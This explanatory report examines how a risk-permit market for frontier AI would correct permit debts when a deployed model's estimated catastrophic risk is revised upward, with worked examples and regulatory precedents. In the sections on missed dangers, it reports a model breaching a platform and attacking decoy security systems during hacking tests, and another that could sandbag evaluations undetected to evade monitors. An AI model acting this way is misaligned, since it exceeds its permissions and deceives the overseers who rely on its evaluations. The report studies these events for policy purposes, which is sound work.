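# Who surrenders extra permits when a deployed AI model proves riskier than declared

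## Risk permits, declared risk and later correction

A risk permit is a tradable right to run a stated chance of a defined catastrophe. In a permit market for frontier AI, developers of the most capable models would have to hold enough permits to cover the chance that those models cause the catastrophe, roughly as power stations in the European Union hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. No such market exists, and the published proposals are partial. They also rely on estimates of the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, whereas power station operators can usually measure their emissions. An estimate made before launch may look too low a year later, and somebody then has to surrender more permits. That could be the developer, the firms that bought its spare permits, a common reserve of permits, or the outside body that approved the first estimate.

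### How the market would run

Risk permits are modelled on cap-and-trade. Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, describes the European scheme that began in 2005. Regulators cap total emissions and distribute permits up to that cap, and firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell their surplus permits to firms that cannot. In the early years there were too many permits and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph puts the fall in covered emissions at roughly 47%.

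With chances of catastrophe in place of tonnes of carbon, the steps would be these:

1. A regulator defines the catastrophe and caps the total chance of it that all developers together may run in one permit year.
2. The regulator issues permits that add up to the cap, by auction or for free.
3. Each developer declares the chance that its model causes the catastrophe during the year. An evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests the model or verifies the figure, checks this declared risk.
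4. The developer surrenders that many permits: it hands them to the regulator, which cancels them. It owes them whether or not anything goes wrong.
5. A developer with permits to spare may sell them. A developer that is short has to buy some, make its model safer, or leave it switched off.

Correction would add a sixth step. If the regulator accepts a revised risk estimate for the same model, a true-up adjusts the number of permits surrendered to match it. The revised estimate is probably closer to the true risk than the declared figure, but nobody can check whether it is.

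The economic reason for charging developers is that most of the danger falls on other people. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that gain from arriving first but bear only part of the hazard their speed adds. In the calibrated model, three racing labs complete the "takeoff period", the run-up to AI that outperforms top human experts, in 18 months. A common rule limiting the labs' research shares would extend this period to 69 months, while one lab holding back alone would extend it much less. Gan's rule doesn't put a price on risk, but a permit price would bear on the same problem by making each lab pay for hazard it now imposes on others for free.

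The regulator also has to define a catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, cover risks that materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). If permits are based only on the chance of crossing that line, a disaster with 60 victims is treated the same as one with 60 million. For misuse of AI by people, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids this problem by recommending expected harm, which weights probability by severity, as the basic quantity. Under either unit, the regulator must still decide who surrenders extra permits after a wrong estimate, and a single defined catastrophe keeps the arithmetic simpler.

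Here, one permit covers a one-in-a-million chance of that catastrophe in one permit year. Adding permits slightly overstates the combined probability of independent risks. For example, risks of 60 and 30 in a million combine to slightly less than 90 in a million, because both could occur in the same year. The difference is about two thousandths of a permit, and it matters only at much higher risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard held for a year, where the monthly figures sum to 12% but the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

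### The nearest proposals

*Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong labeled a crackpot idea in its subtitle, describes the closest thing to a market in the probability of catastrophe itself. The holder of a risk contract starts with a risk budget, which in the post's example is a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world. One permit of the size above equals 200,000 such budgets. For every action, or set of correlated actions, the holder subtracts the probability that it destroys the world, and must do everything possible to keep the balance from falling below zero. Holders may trade their budgets, and anyone who creates a new intelligent agent must give it a share of their own budget.

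The post has an unusual rule for transfers. Before selling permits, the seller deducts from its budget a conservative estimate of the probability that the buyer will break the terms, and it refuses the sale if the budget cannot cover the deduction. The rule counts a breach as if the world had ended. A seller that has 50 one-in-a-million permits and wants to use 20 and sell 30 has none left to cover a deduction. If it sells fewer to make room, a one-in-100,000 chance of a breach takes up ten of the 30 permits, and a three-in-100,000 chance takes up all of them. It is hard to imagine one company vouching for another to that standard, so the rule, applied literally, would stop nearly all trade between firms.

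The rule holds a seller responsible for a doubtful buyer, but the post has no provision for either party when the seller has declared its own risk wrongly. If the seller's risk were revised upward after its budget was gone, its balance would fall below zero, which the contract is meant to prevent.

Commenters went for the measurement problem straight away. One pointed out that carbon emissions are easy to measure, whereas measuring a chance of world destruction at the level of one in a trillion seems very hard. The post's author replied that upper bounds are enough: an engineer who knows how much each extra safeguard cuts the error rate can work out how many safeguards the budget requires. Another commenter answered with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models put its risk low. Upper bounds would help with later correction, since a developer that declares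 a cautious figure leaves less room for an upward revision. But somebody has to estimate the bound too. (A further objection, that a risk already survived leaves no debt, bears on how much a developer owes after a revision.)

Christoph's scheme avoids much of this by measuring permits in units of compute. The regulator caps the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issues tradable permits for it. This base quantity is easy to verify because cloud providers already log compute by the hour for each chip. Independent evaluations then inform a risk multiplier, so a developer with strong safeguards needs fewer permits per unit of compute than one with weak safeguards. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the scheme.

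Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and the multiplier is meant to adjust for the difference. But it also makes the number of permits depend on an estimate of risk again. Suppose a training run uses 100 units at a multiplier of one, and evaluators decide a year later that the multiplier should have been three. The article doesn't address whether the developer would then owe another 200 permits. The permit also attaches to the training run, so the developer's obligation arises before anyone has seen how the finished model behaves in use.

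A third proposal would cap each company's risk as a probability, but companies could not sell any unused allowance. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government could require each frontier company to keep the existential risk it incurs below, for example, 1% a month. That is equivalent to 10,000 one-in-a-million permits per company per month, and the group itself calls the threshold "enormously high" compared with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company met the limit. Each assessment would cover a specific future period, so a worse one would restrict what the company does next, but the company would not have to cover any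 excess risk from earlier months.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses the same market form but aims to reduce wasteful computation, which prices out academics and small companies and uses a lot of energy.

A scheme in units of risk would also need numbers that companies do not now supply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Almost all developers scored below 10% on defining a tolerance; Meta did best, with 22%. A tolerance is the risk a company will accept, not an estimate of the risk it runs, but a company that has never quantified the first is unlikely to have quantified the second. Outside assessors have not supplied these numbers either. The AI Futures Project notes that a recent risk report by METR, an independent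 evaluation group, contains no quantitative risk estimates. Gan compares six rules for slowing a frontier lab by what a regulator would have to observe. For most of them, that is only a record of how the lab uses its compute and models, but for the risk ceiling it is "the hazard itself, as assessed by third parties".

### Why payment comes before the harm

Charging developers only after an accident, as ordinary liability law does, would avoid relying on poor risk estimates, but it fails for the worst cases. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem because an existential catastrophe would leave few if any parties to hold to account, including governments. Companies have a milder version of the problem in disasters that fall well short of extinction. A comment under the post *Secondary Risk Markets* describes a firm's temptation to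 ignore any outcome bad enough to ruin it because "we'll be bankrupt anyway", and adds that an insurer can reason the same way about its own policies. Betting markets have the same problem because, as *Refuge Markets* points out, nobody is left to collect after the end of the world.

The alternative is called "apocalypse insurance", although it works in the reverse order from ordinary insurance. An insurer could sell a policy against the end of the world for almost nothing, because it would never pay a claim. So whoever imposes the risk has to pay the people at risk while they are alive to receive the money, even if the disaster never comes, which means the amount can depend only on the estimated risk.

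Trout turns this into a mandatory government programme. Developers above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Because developers have a reason to understate the risk, Trout would use a scoring method that pays more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted, and would perhaps leave out a developer's own answer when setting its individual fee. The survey would run at regular intervals, such as every year, with the fee scale fixed in between, so a rise in the estimate would increase the next fee. Trout includes no top-up for runs already paid for.

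Risk permits contrast mainly with catastrophe bonds. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), developers pay investors a regular coupon, and investors lose their collateral if a defined AI disaster occurs. The bonds transfer exposure to losses and pay out after the event, whereas a risk permit is tradeable permission to run the risk. AI Frontiers estimates that the industry could at first support $350 million to $500 million of collateral, less than the damage that makes a single event catastrophic under the two state laws, though the market might grow to several billion within years. The case for payment in advance is weaker for disasters that barely meet the legal definition, where bonds and courts could still be useful, and strongest for disasters that would leave no working courts.

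When permits are surrendered in advance, the number required depends on an estimate of the model's risk, so a revised estimate has to trigger any later correction. A regulator that waits for an accident to prove the declaration wrong is relying on ordinary liability instead.

It also makes the correction important to whether the market works. The same discussion under *Secondary Risk Markets* considers a cap of three AI training runs a year, with companies bidding for the slots. The objection there is that the winners would be the companies that expect to make the most money from success, not those least likely to fail. Permits in units of risk partly answer this objection, since a project ten times as dangerous needs ten times as many. But that only holds if the declared risk is about right, because a developer that is too optimistic about its risk pays less to enter and has permits left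 to sell.

### Allowances and credits

Whether a correction can affect the firm that bought those permits depends on the kind of permit. An allowance is a permit that the regulator issues under a cap, and it stays valid whatever its first holder does. A credit is issued because somebody claims to have reduced something, and that claim can prove false. Two of the carbon-market problems that Christoph lists show the difference. Over-allocation means there are too many allowances, though all are valid, while a questionable offset is a credit for a cut that may never have happened.

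Suppose a regulator used credits to manage AI risk. It sets a developer's baseline at 50 in a million and grants one credit for each one in a million by which the developer's risk is below that. The developer declares a risk of 20 in a million, earns 30 credits and sells them. If the estimate is later revised to 60 in a million, the developer was above its baseline all along, and the 30 credits represent a reduction that never happened. The regulator can then cancel, or "invalidate", the credits because they don't meet the scheme's definition of a credit. This leaves a buyer that was relying on them with too few credits, even if the rules contain nothing about buyers.

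With allowances, the same mistake leaves the buyer's permits valid. Suppose the developer receives 50 permits, surrenders 20 and sells 30, and a later estimate shows that its model called for 60. The 30 permits it sold are still valid because the regulator issued them under the cap before the developer declared anything. The developer's error was surrendering too few permits for its own model. Under seller liability, whoever sold permits based on a wrong estimate makes up the shortfall. This suits allowances because it reopens only the seller's account. Under buyer liability, whoever holds or has used the affected permits must replace them. Nothing in the nature of an allowance implies this rule, so a regulator that wants it has to write it into the rules before the sale, when the buyer can still take it into account.

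### Developers A and B

The market in the five steps above issues allowances, and a small example shows the problem. The cap for the permit year is 50 permits, and developer A holds all of them. A declares a risk of 20 in a million for its model, surrenders 20 permits and sells the other 30 to developer B. B runs a model with a declared risk of 30 in a million and surrenders all 30 permits. The total declared risk is 50 in a million, which matches the 50 permits cancelled.

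Later in the year evaluators re-estimate A's model at 60, and the regulator accepts the figure. B's model and its estimate have not changed.

| | Declared risk | Permits surrendered | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Developer B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 90 |

The two developers are now running a risk of 90 in a million against 50 permits, which leaves a gap of 40.

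## Why a deployed model's estimated risk changes

In the example, evaluators tripled the estimated risk of developer A's model, from 20 in a million to 60, without a stated reason. In practice, they would have a reason. A may have lied about the risk, or its tests may have missed something the model could already do. Its safeguards may fail more often than it expected. Perhaps the original estimate was right, and the model became more dangerous later because customers gave it new tools or the world around it changed. Or the evaluators may have found a better way to estimate the same risk.

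All of these causes leave the same gap of 40 permits, but the extra risk begins at different times. If the tests missed something, A's model carried a risk of about 60 in a million from its first day. If customers gave it new tools in the ninth month, 20 in a million may have been correct for the first eight months. Whether the cause should also change who surrenders the extra permits is a separate question, and it is hardest to answer when the evaluator made the mistake.

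### Mistakes in the original estimate

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a frontier developer knowingly understating a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk, but this is weak evidence of honesty because developers publish so few estimates to check. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. But a regulator would need the company's internal test results to tell a knowingly false declaration from an honest one that missed something.

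The closest thing to a missed danger in a released model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026. OpenAI had rated its hacking ability High, one tier below Critical, the top tier of the company's Preparedness Framework. That summer, Sol and an unreleased model were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened while OpenAI's agents were working through a test of hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

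OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test based on the incident. Researchers gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the original evaluation and placed decoys in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The earlier assessment seems to have missed the model's tendency to use a skill without permission more than the skill itself.

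It is less clear that this makes the public version of Sol riskier than OpenAI had declared. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards then in place would have prevented the breach, and its announcement of the new results contains no new rating for Sol. The danger appeared during OpenAI's own testing, so a permit scheme covering only public use wouldn't have counted it.

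Tests can also miss a skill because nobody tried hard enough to bring it out. When Sol later failed every attempt at a difficult simulated network, the evaluators noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. A model could also hide a skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to do it. If a model did it unprompted, the developer and the evaluator could both sign a risk estimate that was too low and have no reason to doubt it.

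A released model's estimated risk also depends on its safeguards, and small errors in estimating their effectiveness have large effects. Suppose A's estimate of 20 in a million assumed that safeguards stop 95% of dangerous attempts, but they actually stop 85%. Then 15% of attempts get through instead of 5%. If all the risk comes from those attempts, it triples to 60 in a million, even though the model is as capable as A said.

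OpenAI's refusal figures are good evidence that safeguards vary a lot between models. On the company's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Sol refused 59% of hacking requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so nearly five times as many got past Sol. The figures are not much evidence that Sol's safeguards fell short of what OpenAI had assumed, because OpenAI gives no earlier figure for Sol on the same set, and separate classifiers also screen what users ask and what the model does.

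Better testing methods can change a model's estimated risk even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, which supported the original conclusion, but the new results could have contradicted it.

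Even a perfect capability test would leave most of the risk estimate undecided. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from a score also requires assumptions about who would attack, what they would attack and how many steps could fail. An evaluator that revises one of those assumptions can double the number of permits a developer must surrender without running a new test.

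### Changes after release

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm. The probabilities behind it depend on how a system interacts with its surroundings, so the risk can change even if the model doesn't. In the simplest example, each user of A's model has the same tiny chance of causing a catastrophe with it, and the number of users triples. A total risk of 20 in a million then rises to almost 60 in a million. There seems to be no public case of anyone raising an official estimate for a released model because of wider use or new tools alone, though a developer can at least forecast its own user numbers.

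Developers also update models without changing their names. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The newer version also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, which is better evidence of a real change. A permit scheme would have to decide whether such an update requires a revised declaration or a new one. A new one seems cleaner, because the developer chose the change and can test the new version before releasing it.

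Because risk changes, Banerjee and Raju propose estimating it continually while a system is in use. Their software predicts how the AI system will behave in its next interactions and compares the prediction with what happens. It treats a mismatch as possible evidence that the system's data, hardware or model has changed, updates its estimate for each of the three, and predicts again. A regulator could in principle get a new estimate every day.

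Continual monitoring seems unlikely to work for catastrophes, because the software never measures the harm or its probability directly. Both have to be estimated from the model's ordinary behaviour. A model with a one-in-50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year would behave, on almost every day, just like a model with three times that chance. The basic version of the framework also leaves out outside tools, human oversight and the setting in which people use the system. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add these factors, but these factors are among the most likely to change after release. Continual monitoring is probably more useful for triggering a proper reassessment than for setting the number of permits required.

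### How far forecasts have moved

The best numbers on how estimates of AI risk respond to evidence come from biology, though they measure risk to the whole world rather than the risk from one model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. When asked to suppose that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert raised that estimate to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

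The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top virologists as of April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study. Most of the experts surveyed in the study had thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers imply that this capability raised the world's risk to five times their baseline. With one permit for each one-in-a-million risk, that is a rise from 3,000 permits to 15,000.

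The median expert in the survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A developer controls only some of these safeguards. If a government repealed its screening law, every capable model could immediately become more dangerous, and a developer that had declared its risk honestly would be short of permits.

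A follow-up in 2026 moved the estimates the other way. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had run a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

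In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict wet lab performance with and without language models. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 27% with language models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After 65 of the participants learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the summary's count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, although it also says that most forecasters revised down slightly. The definition of an outbreak also differed slightly from the 2025 study's, since it included $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths.

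Work on the follow-up began in August 2025 at the earliest, after o3 had matched the virologists, yet its median forecaster started at 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first panel had forecast for that case. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the panels were different and the second median mixes experts with superforecasters. But if a regulator had written the first panel's answer into its rules, multiplying a model's estimated risk by five once it matched the virologists, it would have charged developers for an increase that the second panel didn't see.

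When forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because a would-be attacker faces other obstacles too.

None of this gives the figure for a single developer. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is worth 12,000 permits, and a regulator would have to divide it among all the models that can match the virologists. If there are five of them, taking any one off the market would hardly reduce the danger, because an attacker could use another. By that measure each developer is responsible for almost nothing, although the five together are responsible for the whole increase. (A finding that raises the estimate for many models at once also puts a particular strain on any common reserve.)

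### The cyber-range result

Evidence about named models is better for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range with weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra did in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12.

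Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of AISI's test. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack with the public version. But AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models completed the test and might be able to hack harder networks. AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber ability during 2026.

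OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical before releasing them, so the dates don't support treating either as a deployed model that proved riskier than its developer had declared. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of ability in the coming model. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and released GPT-6 Astra with the Critical rating two days later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the later model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that the safety report for that launch rated it Critical. AISI published after both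 releases and says its results support the rating.

A scheme that counted risk in millionths might still have needed a correction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI later watched the same model break into a network that follows many standard defensive practices. The two tests used different targets, so the results don't conflict. But a developer that had based its number on Irregular's result would have had some reason to raise it after AISI's, whereas a model already in the top tier stays there.

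The delay between testing and publication also creates a problem for permit buyers. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before its launch, and the results became public two weeks after the launch. OpenAI says it tightened the model's safeguards between the test and the launch. If a developer in that position had sold surplus permits in late November, it could have known more about its own risk than the buyers did. A permit scheme would therefore need to specify whether a revised risk estimate takes effect on the day of the test, when the developer learns the result, when the result is published or when the regulator accepts it.

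### What the law requires after a reassessment

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest among current rules to requiring a revised estimate. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds are close to the causes above: new abilities or tools, changed use, serious incidents, and evidence or better methods that undermine the earlier evaluation. Signatories are also expected to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a model's risk is no longer acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the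 model or withdraw it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A higher risk estimate alone isn't an incident, so a developer that raises its estimate for an unmodified model may not have to publish anything. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require published frameworks and will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, rather than 15 days.

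NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises companies to monitor their agents for unexpected activity, keep the evidence and notify the government of incidents. This advice is voluntary, but a permit scheme would need something like it. If the Hugging Face breach had called for a revised risk estimate, OpenAI couldn't have reported one in the first week because it didn't yet know about the breach.

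None of these rules requires a company to surrender extra permits when its model's risk is reassessed. They can require the company to explain itself, report an incident or make its model safer from then on, and a company that breaks them can face penalties. But a developer that honestly declared a risk of 20 and later reports 60 owes nothing for the months in between.

### Who could make a revision official

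AISI has the technical ability to reassess a model, but it is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. In the United States, federal testing of this kind is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Commission's AI Office is better placed because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself, but it has no permit accounts to adjust. Developers revise their own ratings, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra, but it would be unwise to make a developer the only judge of a figure that could cost it money.

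Touzet and colleagues suggest that, to decide whether a model may be deployed, developers should build risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with limits set beforehand. They also want the risk models updated with new evaluations, incidents and attempts to break the safeguards. Under a permit system, a developer, an auditor or a government tester could propose a revised estimate, but only the regulator could accept it. That seems about right, because the body that changes the number of permits owed would be answerable for the decision and wouldn't be reviewing its own earlier work.

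The regulator would also need a standard of proof, and the usual legal standards are poorly suited to this. The most anybody can show is that informed people now put a model's risk at, say, 60 in a million, and those people may disagree widely. In the follow-up survey on outbreaks, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, while the trial lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%. A regulator that waited until the new range of estimates no longer overlapped the old one would almost never revise a model's risk.

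How the regulator combines the estimates could matter as much as the evidence. Suppose five assessors put A's model at 15, 40, 60, 80 and 200 in a million. The median is 60, which leaves A short by 40 permits, and the average is 79, which leaves it short by 59. If the regulator needed all five to agree that the risk was above 20, A would owe nothing. The regulator has to choose the rule before anybody sees the estimates, or a dispute over a revision will become a dispute over how to combine them. It would also help to let assessors see the same evidence and each other's figures before they settle on their own, since the forecasters' range narrowed notably after they did so.

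The fairest standard for an ordinary correction is probably the one applied to the original declaration, which was also just a best estimate. If revisions had to meet a tougher standard, the first estimate would be harder to change, and developers would have a reason to make it low. A regulator that accuses a developer of lying should have to meet a higher standard of proof than it needs to change the estimate. That accusation is about what the company knew at the time, which documents and witnesses can establish.

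## How much is owed when the estimate rises

Once the regulator accepts a revised estimate, it has to convert it into a number of permits. The estimate is a yearly rate, so the number depends on how long the model runs at that rate. The developer owes the revised rate multiplied by the time the model has run, or will run, at that rate during the permit year, minus the permits it has already surrendered:

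D = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … − S

D is the debt in permits, each r is a yearly rate in millionths, each t is the fraction of the year the model spends at that rate, and S is the number of permits already surrendered. (If the rate drifts instead of jumping, the sum becomes an integral, but evaluators will rarely know a model's risk well enough to draw the curve.)

### Four debts from one revision

Developer A surrendered 20 permits for the whole year, and at mid-year the regulator accepts a revised rate of 60 permits a year. If the declared figure was wrong from the start and A keeps running the model unchanged, A owes 60 − 20 = 40 permits, the gap in the original example. If A instead withdraws the model at once, its half-year of operation uses 30 permits, so A owes 10. If A keeps it running but adds safeguards that halve the rate, the year's total is 30 + 15 = 45, so A owes 25. If the declared figure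 was right until conditions changed at mid-year, and A keeps running the model unchanged, the total is 10 + 30 = 40, so A owes 20.

It helps to split each debt at mid-year. Of the 20 permits A surrendered, ten covered the first six months and ten the last six.

| What happened | Total owed | For the first half-year | For the second half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start, model keeps running | 40 | 20 | 20 |
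| Wrong from the start, A withdraws the model | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Wrong from the start, new safeguards halve the rate | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| World changed at mid-year, model keeps running | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The −10 represents permits for months in which the model won't run, which the formula sets against the debt for the past.

When the estimate was wrong from the start, A owes 20 permits for the first half-year whatever it does next. Withdrawing the model saves 30 permits and adding the safeguards saves 15, but only for the second half-year. Requiring permits for the first half-year therefore gives A no extra reason to make the model safer now. The requirement can influence A only earlier, when A is deciding how hard to test and what to declare.

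### When the risk began

If the model keeps running, A owes 40 or 20 depending on when the risk went up, and often nobody will know when that was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for this, which it uses to measure how much risk a fault at a power plant added, even if there was no accident and the operator has fixed the fault. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), analysts compare the yearly rate of damage to the reactor core with and without the fault, then multiply the difference by the fraction of a year the fault lasted. A broken pump that raises the rate from 10 in a million a year to 50 in a million for three months adds a 10 in a million chance of core damage.

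The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for risk analysts, covers faults with no clear starting date. If a part could have failed at any time since it last worked, analysts count half of that period. If the cause is unknown, they count all of it. They usually add the repair time and limit the count to one year, which works much like a look-back period.

Suppose A's model passed a test on 1 January and failed the same test on 1 July, and evaluators know what changed but not when. Counting half the interval puts the change at the start of April. Three months at 20 and nine at 60 average 50, so A owes 30 permits. If A can't explain the change at all, it owes 40, which gives it a reason to investigate. The rule on repairs also affects the amount, so if A takes a month to install and test its new safeguards, it owes 27.5 permits instead of 25.

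This is a good precedent for measuring past risk but a weaker one for charging for it, because the NRC uses the result mainly to decide how closely to inspect a plant. The NRC also counts only faults caused by the operator's deficient performance, and treats random failures as part of the plant's normal risk. On that principle, A would owe nothing for the past if it had done everything a regulator could reasonably expect.

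### A risk that did no harm

Past errors are easier to correct in carbon markets because the carbon is still in the air. If a power station failed to report a tonne of carbon dioxide last year, that tonne is still warming the planet, and making the station surrender another permit can prevent a later tonne from being emitted. A's extra risk in the first half of the year passed without a catastrophe, so surrendering the 20 permits for those months would not repair any harm.

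A commenter on *Risk Contracts* illustrated this objection with a trip to the cinema. Someone who plans on Thursday to drive there on Friday accepts a small chance of dying on the road. By Saturday the driver is home unharmed, so "the budget replenishes". The commenter also objected to adding risks up, but that makes almost no difference for risks as small as A's.

The point about survival is harder to answer. The post's author replied that the budget measures what fraction of possible futures an action has spoiled, whether or not we live in one of the unspoiled ones. That describes how the budget works, but it doesn't explain why anyone should still care about it once we have survived.

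Still, surviving the first six months doesn't make the next six safer. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, however long it has been since the last one. On that model, A's risk for the second half of the year is 30 in a million whether or not the first half passed without a catastrophe. So the objection applies only to the 20 permits for the first six months, not to those for the rest of the year.

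### Reasons to charge for the past anyway

One reason to charge for the months before the correction is deterrence. Suppose a developer declares a risk that requires 20 permits a year but privately thinks the right number is 60, and evaluators catch it at mid-year. If it owes the higher rate only for the remaining months, it surrenders 40 permits over the year, 20 fewer than an honest developer. Charging for the earlier months removes that gain, although a developer that might never be caught still comes out ahead on average, which is the case for penalty multiples. This reasoning holds even if those months passed without a catastrophe, because the charge is meant to affect the next declaration. The argument is weaker for a developer that ran every sensible test and was still wrong. Charging that developer might encourage it to invent better tests, but mostly makes its costs harder to predict.

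Another reason applies if the cap covers several years. Suppose the regulator caps developers' total risk at 500 in a million over ten years, or 50 a year, and A and B run 90 in the first year. That year's permits have all been used, so A has to take its 40 from later years, which keeps the ten-year total at 500. If the regulator forgives the debt, the total rises to 540. If developers expect to be forgiven every time, they could run 90 every year, or 900 in all.

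The commenter could reply that, once the first year has passed safely, everybody faces 450 over the next nine years, and cutting that to 410 makes up for nothing. That is true if the first year is considered alone. But the regulator promised a cap of 500 before anybody knew how the first year would go, and relaxing the cap after every lucky escape would allow more than 500 in total. This argument requires a cap that runs across years. If each year has its own cap, the regulator can still limit the remaining months of that year, but collecting permits later won't lower the total for a year that has ended.

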